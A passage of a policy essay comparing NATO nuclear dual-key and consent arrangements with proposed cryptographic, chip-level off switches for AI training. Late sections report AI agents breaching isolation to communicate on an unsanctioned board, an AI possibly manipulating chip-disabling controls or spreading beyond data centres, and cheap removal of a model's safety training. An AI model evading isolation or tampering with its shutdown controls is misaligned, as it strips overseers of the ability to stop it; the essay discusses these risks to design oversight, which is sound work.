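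Kennet asked who "the United States" meant. A president could delegate the authority to fire, and if he and the vice-president were dead or missing, his powers would pass to the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Kennet said he had repeatedly asked ministers how far they had agreed to this and received no answer. A president's promise is harder to rely on if somebody else may give the order, perhaps without knowing exactly what the two leaders agreed.

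On 15 November the Labour peer Lord Jenkins of Putney asked the government to delay the missiles until it had a key, because a poll had shown that 94% of the population wanted one. He proposed that one of the two people who fired each missile should be an RAF officer. He also wanted the coded launch order to have two parts, one known only to the prime minister. This was the split code that NATO had never adopted for its coded locks.

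The 94% came from a National Opinion Poll survey in the Daily Mail. The Press reported in *Poll shows British distrust of Reagan* that respondents wanted "dual control" of the American missiles, while Jenkins used the narrower term "dual key control". Someone who wanted only a British say in the decision might have answered yes, and the government read the result that way. But the newspaper also reported that 74% still wanted the system if it cost £1 billion, which suggests most people wanted more than the existing promise.

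The survey followed the American invasion of Grenada, a Commonwealth country, on 25 October, and found that 68% expected the United States to fire cruise missiles from Britain against the British government's wishes. In MORI's *Grenada, Lebanon and Nuclear Weapons* (1983), a poll taken three days after the invasion, 73% said America would fire the missiles even if the British government objected. Grenada probably strengthened the demand for a key but did not create it, since Kennet had put support for one at 92% the previous May.

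### The government's reply

The government's main public argument against having a key was cost. Under the American offer of 1979, Britain could have had a key by buying the missiles and operating them itself, while the United States kept the warheads. Heseltine put the price at about £1,000 million, and Blaker said it would also take well over 1,000 extra servicemen. Blaker had already told Parliament that doing without a key "was our decision, taken in the interests of saving costs" (Hansard, 1981).

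But £1,000 million was the price of the whole missile force. Rodgers and Kennet wanted a British control fitted to missiles that the United States would still own. Blaker admitted that the government had never discussed this with Washington, and said that no host country had ever held a key to a weapon it did not own. When his colleague Lord Trefgarne repeated the point in the Lords, Kennet asked why Britain could not set a precedent. Trefgarne replied that the existing arrangements were equally good, which Kennet called "a circular argument".

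Neither set of March minutes lists cost among the objections to a key. Heseltine also told the Commons that there was "no American argument against it". But in March ministers had heard that Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, feared grave damage to deterrence if other allies sought special arrangements like Britain's. The public argument about trust was closer to what ministers had discussed in private. Trefgarne said that asking for a key would signal to the Soviet Union and the rest of NATO that Britain no longer trusted the United States, which trusted Britain enough to sell it Trident.

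Thatcher argued that Britain already had what the critics wanted. In a letter of 2 December from 10 Downing Street (1983), she wrote that Reagan had made it clear that the arrangements were "tantamount to a veto", so there was "no possibility" of anyone firing the missiles from British territory without the prime minister's agreement. She fairly described what Washington had promised but overstated what the equipment ensured, because the American crews needed nothing from a British officer to fire the missiles.

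### How the promise worked in 1973 and 1986

Two crises show how the United States treated Britain when American leaders wanted to act quickly. On the night of 24 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might act alone and send troops to the region. In response, a small group of American officials led by Henry Kissinger raised the alert level of American forces around the world, including those in Britain. Kissinger told the British ambassador after the order had gone out.

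This did not clearly break the promise, since Murphy–Dean let commanders disperse armed aircraft, or even put them in the air, without consulting anyone in London. But the alert could have made British bases a target, and the British government had no part in the decision. As with the Thor alert of 1962, a key that blocked only the launch would not have helped.

The promise worked much better in April 1986, when Reagan asked to use American F-111 bombers based in England for a raid on Libya, which he blamed for bombing a Berlin nightclub. Thatcher first questioned the targets and the legal grounds. She agreed once Washington presented the raid as self-defence against targets linked to terrorism, and the aircraft took off less than a week after the request. They carried conventional bombs. When a member of Parliament asked the next month which agreement covered such weapons, the government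 quoted the joint-decision text of 1952, according to Hansard (1986).

Thatcher had days to ask questions, whereas a prime minister consulted about a nuclear launch might have had minutes. Because she agreed, nobody learned what the United States would have done if she had refused. She was also under pressure to agree, having relied on American help in the Falklands war four years earlier, and a key would not have removed that pressure.

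### What a key adds, and its price

The British debate produced four possible arrangements, which differ in what would have stopped a launch that Britain opposed:

| Arrangement | What would have stopped the launch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Joint decision only | The president's word | Public distrust |
| Joint decision, with a separate British message to the base | American crews obeying a rule that the order was invalid without it | A second communications channel and some delay |
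| A British officer or half the code, on American missiles | The crew's inability to fire | Unknown, because Britain never asked; probably some American trust |
| British missiles and crews, with American warheads | The British crew | About £1,000 million and over 1,000 servicemen |

A key makes a difference only if the person giving the order ignores the promise or has no time to keep it. Ministers thought this almost impossible, while about seven in ten of the public expected it. That disagreement explains most of the dispute, because a key was worth its £1,000 million cost only if the promise was likely enough to fail.

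The ministers' confidence rested on thirty years of alliance and on the American government having other weapons it could use. Rivals sharing control of AI training would have no such alliance, so a promise alone would reassure them much less. A key would also have fewer drawbacks for them. Ministers worried most that missiles would frighten an enemy less if it knew a second government could refuse a launch, but a training run does not have to frighten anyone. However, a government with enough unlocked chips elsewhere could still move its training there.

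## How consent to nuclear use would be obtained in NATO today

The Thor, Jupiter and cruise missile arrangements were each made between two governments. In the early 1960s NATO tried to design a nuclear force that many governments would control together, but its members could not agree on how they would decide to fire it. They settled for consultation instead, and NATO's present procedure for using the American bombs in Europe developed from that choice.

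### From a shared fleet to a planning group

The United States proposed a multilateral force, a fleet of missile-carrying ships that several allies would own jointly and sail with mixed crews. It would have given countries without nuclear weapons, above all West Germany, a share in NATO's deterrent without bombs of their own.

The difficulty was who would decide to fire. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels 2022) describes several schemes from these years. The strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that all 15 members set policy by consensus in peacetime, and that five of them decide by majority in war. The United States and Britain could then have voted against using the missiles and been outvoted by three countries that had no nuclear weapons. General Norstad, by then retired as supreme commander, also wanted a small group to decide by majority, but he would have let a dissenting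 member withhold any nuclear forces it had not already committed to NATO. Dirk Stikker, the alliance's secretary general, proposed either weighted votes or a restricted group of states, but the United States accepted neither.

An American veto over the proposed fleet's missiles would have left the Europeans with little more say than before, but without one the allies could have started a nuclear war against Washington's wishes. Nobody found a compromise. France refused to take part, Britain doubted that the fleet was worth its cost, and by the mid-1960s NATO had given up on sharing hardware. In December 1966 it created the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), in which defence ministers discuss nuclear policy. Every ally except France now belongs to it.

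The Soviet Union also influenced this outcome. According to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023), Soviet officials made clear in 1966, during negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that planning and consultation within NATO did not worry them. The Americans assured them that the United States would never give up its veto over launching its own weapons. The two governments then wrote the treaty's first two articles to allow NATO's existing arrangements while denying West Germany control of nuclear weapons. Moscow cared about who could start a nuclear attack, so an extra ally that could only object was no threat to it. A rival outside an AI agreement might take the same view of new key holders if they could only stop training.

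### What consultation was worth in the Cold War

In May 1962, the allies agreed at Athens on when they would consult before using nuclear weapons. Their commitment was stronger for attacks that would leave more time to consult. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, they accepted that there might be almost no opportunity to do so. If it launched a large conventional attack, they expected to consult. If it launched a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, the decision would be "subject to prior consultation".

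In 1968 NATO agreed to give "special weight", but not a veto, to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were the countries whose territory the weapons would be used on or launched from, and those providing the warheads, the aircraft or missiles, or the crews. Norway had asked in 1960 for a rule that no allied weapon would strike targets on its territory without its approval, but Norstad had offered only to seek approval "to the maximum practicable extent".

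Manlio Brosio, Stikker's successor as NATO secretary general, tried to settle the procedure with a questionnaire in the summer of 1968. One question was who would make the final decision. The other allies broadly agreed on their answers, but the United States deliberately gave none. Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, told Brosio that detailed procedures might paralyse the decision-maker and tempt the Soviet Union to test the alliance. An American position paper argued more specifically that an enemy must not think it could block a decision by destroying a single channel of consultation. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told his colleagues that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view.

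Not all European governments wanted more control. West Germany repeatedly asked for assurances that it would be consulted, but it also feared that long discussions would delay a nuclear response while fighting destroyed the German interior. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government worried that voters would press the government to refuse nuclear use if they knew Denmark could influence the decision. Some governments may also be reluctant to hold a key to an AI off switch, because the public would blame them for whatever they allowed or stopped.

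Michaels concludes that NATO kept the process deliberately vague to protect its unity in peacetime, and that the decision would probably have been chaotic in war. An article in War on the Rocks is more positive about consultation, and argues that the allies had real influence over the guidelines NATO adopted in 1969 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, which was essential to reassuring them. Both judgements can be right, because the allies helped to decide in advance what kinds of nuclear use would be acceptable but had no guarantee that anyone would listen to them when the weapons were about to be used.

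### Where the bombs are and who would fly them

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* estimates that the United States had about 100 tactical nuclear bombs at European air bases in February 2026. All are versions of the B61, an air-dropped bomb. The figures for each base below are 2023 estimates by Kristensen and colleagues. The aircraft are those Alberque listed in June 2026 in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*.

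| Base | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them | Would the mission need the host's crews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s | Yes |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados | Yes |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As | Yes |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados | Yes |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s | No |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American or other allied aircraft, flown in for the purpose | No |
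| Lakenheath, Britain | Disputed | American F-15Es and F-35As | No |

By these estimates, only about half the bombs are meant for host states' pilots. The aircraft at the first four bases are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons.

Experts disagree about whether US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath in Britain. Alberque argues in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath* that the United States moved bombs there between 15 and 18 July 2025. They would be the first on British soil since 2008. The Federation of American Scientists found strong signs of a transfer but doubted that it had already happened, because the Air Force had not finished the kind of security fence that protects nuclear areas at other bases.

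The bombs are stored in vaults that rise through the floors of the aircraft shelters, and each vault holds up to four. At the bases where the host would fly the mission, an American munitions support squadron guards and maintains the weapons and, if ordered, would hand them to the host's air force. The bombs have coded locks (PALs), and the United States controls the codes. It keeps secret which American headquarters holds the codes and when that headquarters would send them to a base.

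Britain plans to join the countries that fly their own aircraft on NATO nuclear missions. In June 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 F-35As able to carry the B61. Alberque expects them to be based at Marham, in Norfolk, and to collect their bombs from Lakenheath. Britain could then stop its own jets' missions by keeping its pilots on the ground, a power it never had over the cruise missiles at Greenham Common. It would gain no such power over the American squadrons at Lakenheath.

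### A decision to use one bomb

Suppose that NATO's supreme commander wanted an Italian Tornado to drop a bomb stored at Ghedi. There would be four steps:

| Step | Whose consent | What makes it necessary | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commander or an attacked government asks to use the bomb | Nobody's | Only practice | The present message procedure |
| NATO considers the request | The members of the NPG | Declared policy | How long they would have, and what would happen if they disagreed |
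| The United States authorises use | The American president | American law, custody and the coded lock | The codes and who holds them |
| Italy releases its aircraft and crew | The Italian government | Physical fact, and a written agreement | Any later agreements on procedure |

General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander, described the first step to the US Senate in 1982. He would send an early notification to get political leaders thinking about giving permission, then a warning that a request was coming, and finally the request. The request would go simultaneously to NATO headquarters, every member's defence minister and the two nuclear powers, the United States and Britain. The US president would not have to wait for a request. A 1969 American paper maintained that even after a formal request, Washington need not consult NATO until it had tentatively decided to agree.

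The second step now looks much stricter on paper than it did in the Cold War. A February 2022 NATO factsheet said that a nuclear mission could go ahead only after "explicit political approval" by the NPG. Michaels found that during the Cold War the NPG planned policy in peacetime and was not expected to play a substantial part in wartime decisions. Majnemer (2025), in *A Nuclear Veto?*, reads the new wording as a commitment to consensus, which would need 31 governments to agree. NATO's main page on nuclear policy, updated in May 2026, calls the NPG a forum for decisions "in peacetime, crisis and conflict" but omits the explicit approval condition.

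This is a policy, not a legal duty. The North Atlantic Treaty lets each ally respond to an attack with whatever action it thinks necessary, and does not mention nuclear weapons. Allies that host no bombs could do little to enforce the policy. Some have agreed to support a nuclear mission with conventional forces, for example by refuelling bombers or attacking air defences, and could withhold this help. Majnemer points out that the United States could use its own forces instead, or some allies might help without NATO's approval.

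Only the president's consent rests on both law (the custody rule) and equipment (the coded lock). According to the 2022 factsheet, the British prime minister must also authorise use, but Kristensen and colleagues could not see why an American bomb would need this. Perhaps the wording was meant to cover British weapons as well, since Britain assigns its nuclear submarines to the defence of NATO.

At the last step, the American squadron would hand over the bomb and the Italian government would have to let its crew take off. Besides having the aircraft, Italy negotiated a separate agreement in 1962, under which the decision to use American weapons stored in Italy would be taken "only in agreement with the Governments of Italy" and the United States. The Americans had first offered a vague reference to procedures set by the supreme commander, but the Italians insisted that the need for their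 consent be put in writing.

The agreements with most other hosts are still classified, and the Canadian case shows that a secret annex can make a host's veto much weaker than the main agreement suggests. Canada's 1963 agreement required both governments to authorise the use of American warheads stored there. An exchange of notes in 1965 then listed emergencies in which the commander of North America's joint air defences could act without Canadian approval.

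Individual crew members may also have a reason to refuse. Guidelines issued to German soldiers in 2008 forbade them to take part in using nuclear weapons, even though German pilots were training to do so. According to Kristensen and colleagues, a 2018 revision reportedly dropped the prohibition. A government that promises to release its crews should check that its law allows them to fly the mission. Similarly, a government that agrees to halt AI training needs the legal power to order data centre operators to stop.

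### Whether the host has a veto

NATO states on its nuclear policy page that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe. It also states that the allies keep political control of NATO's nuclear deterrence "at all times and under all circumstances". Both statements can be true only if "control" has two meanings, as "custody" did in the dispute between Congress and the Pentagon. The United States decides whether a bomb can be used at all, but a host country can refuse to carry it on its own aircraft.

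Majnemer calls the host country's power a "practical veto". When the host's air force has the mission, its government can reliably ground its own pilots by ordering them to stand down. But the United States could keep the bombs and bring in its own aircraft, or fly the bombs out and use them from somewhere else, so the host's refusal might only delay a determined president. At Aviano, American crews are already on the base. To stop them, Italy would have to close its airspace or obstruct the aircraft on the ground. Majnemer thinks it unclear whether any host would be willing or able to do this.

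Turkey stores more bombs than Belgium, Germany or the Netherlands, but it does not let the United States station bombers permanently at Incirlik. In a crisis, American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the weapons, or someone would have to move the weapons to another base. Turkey would therefore have a chance to refuse the aircraft entry before an American crew got near a bomb. Italy gave up that chance at Aviano by accepting both the bombs and the American squadrons.

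A host can also claim a veto that outsiders cannot verify. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, said in 2023 that he had a veto over the Russian nuclear weapons in his country. Kristensen and colleagues could not tell how much influence he had. He had published no agreement giving him a veto, and nobody had shown that Russia needed a Belarusian crew to use the weapons.

Majnemer gives several reasons why NATO hosts might hesitate to approve nuclear use. The hosts are all some distance from the alliance's eastern border, so they have less to fear from a Russian invasion than Poland or the Baltic states. In a survey after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, majorities in Germany and the Netherlands opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Turkey has friendlier relations with Russia and has blocked consensus in NATO when it suited its interests. If Moscow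 expects a host to refuse, the bombs deter Russia less, which worries the allies closest to Russia.

If the veto were removed, a host could not block a decision it opposed, even though Russia might attack the host's bases because of it. Consultation is of little use to an ally that no longer expects the United States to keep its agreements. Majnemer argues that the arrangement depends on trust in the United States, and that the Trump administration has weakened that trust by threatening allies' territory and casting doubt on its commitment to defend them.

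A country where a foreign company trains AI models is in some ways like Italy at Aviano, since the staff and equipment are not its own. But its veto would be stronger than Italy's, because an aircraft needs the runway for only a few minutes, while a training run needs electricity and cooling for weeks and the host can cut off either at any time. The company could still resume training elsewhere if it kept a copy of the saved weights abroad.

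### More air forces and perhaps more hosts

The United States was discussing a wider arrangement with its allies in 2026. The Aviationist, summarising a Financial Times report of 2 June, wrote that American officials were open to letting more countries host dual-capable aircraft, and that Poland and the Baltic states were interested. An agreement was not imminent, according to *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026).

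Alberque doubts that the United States will soon store nuclear bombs in new countries. Each new host would need an agreement on military atomic cooperation, which has to go before Congress, and another on storage, custody and costs. A host that wanted to fly the nuclear mission itself would also need a technical agreement between its air force and the US Air Force. He thinks NATO is more likely to certify F-35As belonging to allies that have no bombs on their soil. Going by the orders he lists, eight more air forces could take part. The number of allied F-35As available for the mission would rise from about 213 to between 570 and 600 once all had been delivered.

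Certifying more allied air forces for nuclear missions would weaken each government's veto without any change to the rules. If Belgium refused to fly today, the United States could turn to three other allied air forces or to its own. With a dozen allied air forces certified, one government's refusal would matter even less, although the aircraft would still have to collect bombs from a host's territory. A veto based on a physical contribution weakens as that contribution becomes easier to replace. A country that hosted one of an AI company's twenty data centres would have a weak veto for the same reason.

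When the NPG's ministers met on 18 June 2026, they promised in a short statement to modernise the alliance's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning, but they did not explain how members would approve a mission (NATO, 2026). The UK Defence Journal reported that this was their first such statement since 2007. A senior NATO official told the journal that better planning and communications would let allies decide "at the speed of relevance", but did not specify how fast that was.

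### What the exercises test

Lack of time may be a greater obstacle than disagreement. Kristensen and colleagues find it hard to imagine all the allies approving nuclear use unless an enemy had already used nuclear weapons against one of them. They also doubt there would be time for high-level consultation during a full-scale nuclear exchange. The only evidence of how the procedure works in practice comes from exercises, which have mostly tested the easier parts.

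The WINTEX-75 exercise came closest to a full rehearsal. The supreme commanders for Europe and the Atlantic sent warnings and requests to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, which passed its views through the secretary general to the nuclear powers. National capitals also took part, and in London a mock Cabinet considered the messages. The messages took so long to arrive that American officials were concerned. The West German ambassador complained that his country had sent senior people while others had not, which made the result less useful. After a similar exercise in 1977, an American assessment found that players tended to skip the hard decisions involved in taking 15 nations to war.

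No political leaders took part in Able Archer, the exercise of November 1983. Its main purpose was to check that the military could carry out an order to use nuclear weapons. According to Michaels, military staff or officials who would not make the decision in a real crisis played the political authorities in most such exercises.

A participant in an earlier exercise, Fallex 68, noticed that staff officers tried to make the military situation sound desperate enough for leaders to grant their requests. These officers were also the leaders' main source of information about the battle. AI key holders would face the same problem whenever the developer, or a government that wanted to stop a rival, prepared the evidence for them. This is another reason for each key holder to have its own evaluators.

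NATO now holds an exercise called Steadfast Noon every October. In 2026 Italy hosted it, and forces from 17 countries took part over ten days. Cook (2026), in *NATO presses ahead with 'Steadfast Noon' nuclear drill after Russia's nuclear warning*, reported that the exercise would involve no nuclear warheads and that officials refused to describe the scenarios. Stavrou (2026), in *Steadfast Noon 2026*, writes that crews practise moving weapons safely from the underground vaults to the aircraft. The public does not know whether 31 governments have also practised reaching a decision in the time they would have.

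## Finding something to lock in AI training

The nuclear bombs at Ghedi are easy to control because each sits in a known vault, a small American squadron can guard it, nobody can copy it, and dropping it is a single act. Bellovin's rule of blocking the one path an action must take is easy to apply to nuclear weapons, because every nuclear attack needs a warhead. An AI training run lasts weeks and combines chips, electricity, data, software and skilled people, so designers of an off switch first have to decide which of these to lock.

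### Candidates for the warhead's role

Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI training, and the trained model itself, on four properties: how easily a government can detect them, measure them and deny people access to them, and how few suppliers they have. Computing power scored high on all four. Data, algorithms and skilled people never scored above medium. A trained model scored high only on the last property, because few organisations can make one.

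Similar questions help to compare five candidates for a lock:

| What to lock | Can inspectors find it? | Can they guard it? | Can a developer copy or replace it? | What a lock would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | New ones, at the factory; many sold ones are hard to trace | Yes, in large clusters | Not copy; replacement is slow | Large training runs, and running models on a large scale |
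| Data centres | The largest, yes | Yes | A run can move to another site | Everything inside, including harmless work |
| Power supply | Yes | Yes, if they also control backup generators | Partly, with generators | Everything inside, including harmless work |
| Model weights | Not reliably | Only while there are few copies | Copying is quick and almost free | Running or retraining that model |
| Research knowledge | Only through the people who have it | No | It spreads freely | Improvements that make training cheaper |

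Chips are the best candidate for a lock, but they are more like the equipment used to make nuclear weapons than the finished weapons that NATO's keys controlled. Sastry and colleagues compare an AI chip to a centrifuge that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Centrifuges and enrichment plants also have peaceful uses.

The closest thing AI has to a finished weapon is a file of model weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals a finished model skips training, the most expensive stage, whereas a thief with a nuclear weapon design still has to obtain uranium or plutonium.

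The largest data centres are almost impossible to hide. According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, their size and power use would reveal them to satellites and to anyone monitoring the grid. But finding a building does not show what its chips are doing, and power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes programs that recognised training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against an operator who disguises the work.

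Cutting the electricity avoids that problem because it stops every job at once. Barnett treats this as a last resort for states that do not trust subtler monitoring. They would switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, much as Macmillan's experts wanted inspectors to look at empty Thor ramps in 1962. This would be strong evidence that the chips were idle, but the state would lose the use of its existing models, including harmless ones.

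Research knowledge is the hardest to lock. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, and a published training method spreads just as easily. Researchers are easier to find, and Barnett notes that relatively few can advance the most capable models, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Regular interviews with these researchers might reveal one, but not if they moved to a country that refused to take part.

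### Which measures reach training, finished models and research

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could support a halt. It judges that 15 face no remaining technical obstacle, 12 still need significant work and eight have no working prototype. An authority might have to restrict training, post-training, the running of finished models or research into better methods.

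| Type of measure | Examples rated high | Examples rated low | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Chips that report their own location | Training, and running models on large clusters |
| Controlling chip production | Watching for new factories; verifiably closing factories | Checking that new chips contain control features | Future training and future running of models |
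| Controlling how chips are used | Limits on the size of training runs; controls at the data centre | Controls inside chips; monitoring software | Training, and running models on monitored chips |
| Watching developers | Outside evaluations; whistleblowers; espionage | AI systems that audit other AI systems | All activities, but only by revealing them |
| Limiting the spread of models | Restricting who may use or download a model | Models that work only on certain hardware or resist retraining | Running and post-training |
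| Restricting research | Tracking key researchers; instructing AI models not to help with such research | None | Research |

Most measures that need new features inside a chip are rated low, while inspections and record-keeping are rated high. An AI off switch would probably have to start with these, just as NATO had sentries before it had coded locks. However, the ratings cover only the technology. Inspections require no new invention, but they can't happen unless a rival lets inspectors into its data centre.

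These measures are easiest to apply to training because it uses the most chips. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Post-training can also be very cheap. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

A lock on large clusters would miss work on that scale, as well as some specialised models. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took roughly a hundredth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Once a dangerous model existed, the authority would have to monitor even small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

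### Stopping a run and starting it again

A developer can stop a training run and resume it with little loss, whereas nobody could recall a Thor missile after launch. Training runs are often interrupted anyway. Rahman notes that Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Developers already rely on saved weights to recover from such failures, and key holders could do the same when halting a run. The operator would stop the chips, and inspectors would hold the latest copy of the weights until the key holders reached a decision.

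The cost of such a halt depends mostly on its length. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues used a cloud price of about $5.60 per chip per hour. At that price, leaving 16,384 chips idle would cost about $2.2 million a day, or $66 million for 30 days. The developer could recover some of this money by running finished models on the chips during the halt, but that would not restore any lead it lost to a rival that kept training.

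The saved weights could also let the wrong people resume the run. They are harder to seal than a warhead because a large run keeps copies on many chips and saves more as it goes. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, so a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

A halt also would not stop copies that somebody was already running elsewhere. Key holders can lift a halt they ordered too early, but they may be unable to undo the consequences of ordering one too late.

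### A lock on something that can act

A bomb does not act on its own lock, but AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, can act on the computers around them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another on an unsanctioned message board. An off switch made only of software might have similar weaknesses, although getting round isolation is not the same as disabling a switch.

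Sastry and colleagues warn that an AI system with unintended goals might manipulate a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. The danger is small early in training, when the model only makes predictions and has no tools. It grows later, when developers have the model practise tasks with working software, or if they use finished models to run the data centre. The designers of PALs worried about people who might seize a weapon and try to bypass its lock, but designers of an AI off switch also have to consider a program already inside the data centre's network.

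Some part of the switch should therefore be beyond any model's control, such as a circuit breaker that a person opens by hand. The switch must also work before an AI system spreads beyond data centres. Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to shut down a system still confined to data centres, but they do not know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers. For that case, they suggest studying options that include turning off parts of the electrical grid.

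### How chip controls could stop working

*The Closing Window* starts from a plan for restraining AI in which governments would ban training runs above a certain size and move all but the smallest clusters of chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that undermined the limit, and verify one another's compliance. Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make the plan harder or impossible to carry out. Several of them would directly weaken a lock on chips.

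Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. The upper figure comes from Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher, who was measuring how quickly developers catch up with existing models.

Suppose that a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and that inspectors ignore clusters of 16 chips or fewer, roughly the limit in one proposed treaty. Suppose also that chips do not improve and training time stays the same. At the lower of these rates, an unmonitored cluster could train the model after about eight years, compared with just over two at the higher rate. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement might slow the improvement in methods to 50% a year, which would extend the period to about 22 years.

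Barnett gives no such estimate for chips outside monitored sites, and argues that nobody knows how many would be too many. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. But smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and the trade can be large. In March 2026, US authorities charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to open their military data centres. A country could put nearly all its chips under inspection and still have enough left for a secret training run.

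Developers can also spread training over many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool chips over the internet. The companies' sites would still be easy to find. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes splitting a ten-gigawatt training run among ten one-gigawatt sites. If the sites were in ten different countries, each country would control only a tenth of the run. Some newer methods let training continue when part of the hardware fails, so closing one site might slow the run without stopping it.

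Small, unregistered sites would be harder to find. Rahman's simulations suggest that spreading a run about half the size of GPT-4's over small sites with ordinary internet connections would roughly triple its cost, and that much larger runs would lose even more efficiency. These estimates extrapolate a long way, because the largest published run of this kind used only about an eightieth of Llama 3.1's computation. Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would expose such a project, but thinks that chip registries, whistleblowers and surprise inspections together could. Spreading training out takes more chips, and a good registry makes those harder to acquire unnoticed.

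Governments could reverse only some of these changes. Barnett considers it difficult to bring untracked chips back under control, and almost impossible to undo progress in methods or the creation of a dangerous model. Governments might pass the point of no return without knowing it, since nobody can yet say exactly where it is.

### Why chips may still be the best place for a lock

According to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that each type of equipment or material that nuclear exporters agree to control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. New chips should therefore be easier to track than many nuclear goods, although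 they give off no radiation for border guards to detect.

Training the most capable models has also taken more computation each year, even though matching an older model's performance has taken less. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew by four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024. Belfield projected that a training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips of the kind common in 2024, and as much power as a city of a million people. Only a handful of companies could afford such a run, and none could hide it. If the main danger comes from the most advanced models, governments would need to oversee only those few companies.

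A long halt would weaken this argument. The most advanced models would stop improving, while continued research would reduce the number of chips needed to match them, so smaller groups would gradually catch up. Barnett therefore thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well. Belfield accepts that the case for chips would be much weaker if more computing power stopped producing better models, if methods improved sharply, or if training could spread over many sites.

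Secure control features inside chips may take too long to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that another four years would pass before enough chips in use had them. The total is five and a half to eight years. In the example above, an unmonitored cluster could train the dangerous model after about eight years at the slower rate of progress, so the features might arrive just in time, but at the faster rate they would be years too late. Until they are ready, governments would have to rely on chip registries, inspectors and the ability to cut the power.

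## Building a lock that needs several signatures

NATO never split a weapon's code between governments, so its coded locks strengthened only the American veto. A lock on AI chips could instead enforce joint consent to training by combining two techniques. Cryptographers know how to make an approval that no government can produce alone, and engineers have designed chips that would stop working when their permission runs out.

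### From a proposed run to a working chip

A jointly approved training run would go through six steps:

1. The developer tells the key holders which chips it wants to use, how much computation it needs, what data and methods it will use, and how it will test the model along the way.
2. Each key holder has its own evaluators check the plan.
3. Those who approve sign a licence for those chips, which covers a limited time or amount of computation.
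4. The chips check the signature and start work.
5. The developer reports its progress before the licence runs out, and the key holders decide whether to sign another.
6. If too few of them sign, the chips stop.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the checking and stopping into a chip. The designer would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block would control a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, and would keep a count of how many more operations it may perform. The count starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the count reaches zero, the block stops and the chip can no longer compute properly.

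To get a licence, the block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's owner. The licence that comes back is valid only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. The block checks the licence's signature with a public key, a number that lets anyone verify a signature but not forge one. The manufacturer builds this key permanently into the circuit. The secret key stays with whoever grants the licences, so a thief who takes the chip apart will not find it.

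The design uses permission that expires because the chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that refusing to renew a time-limited licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. An owner who blocks messages also blocks the licence renewals the chip needs to keep running.

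The key holders could not sign all these licences by hand. If each of 16,384 chips had 1,000 blocks, they would have to supply about 16 million licences at every renewal. They would instead approve the run once, and machines under their control would sign the licences. Those machines would have to be available at all hours, because the count returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, and a routine hardware repair could otherwise delay the whole run.

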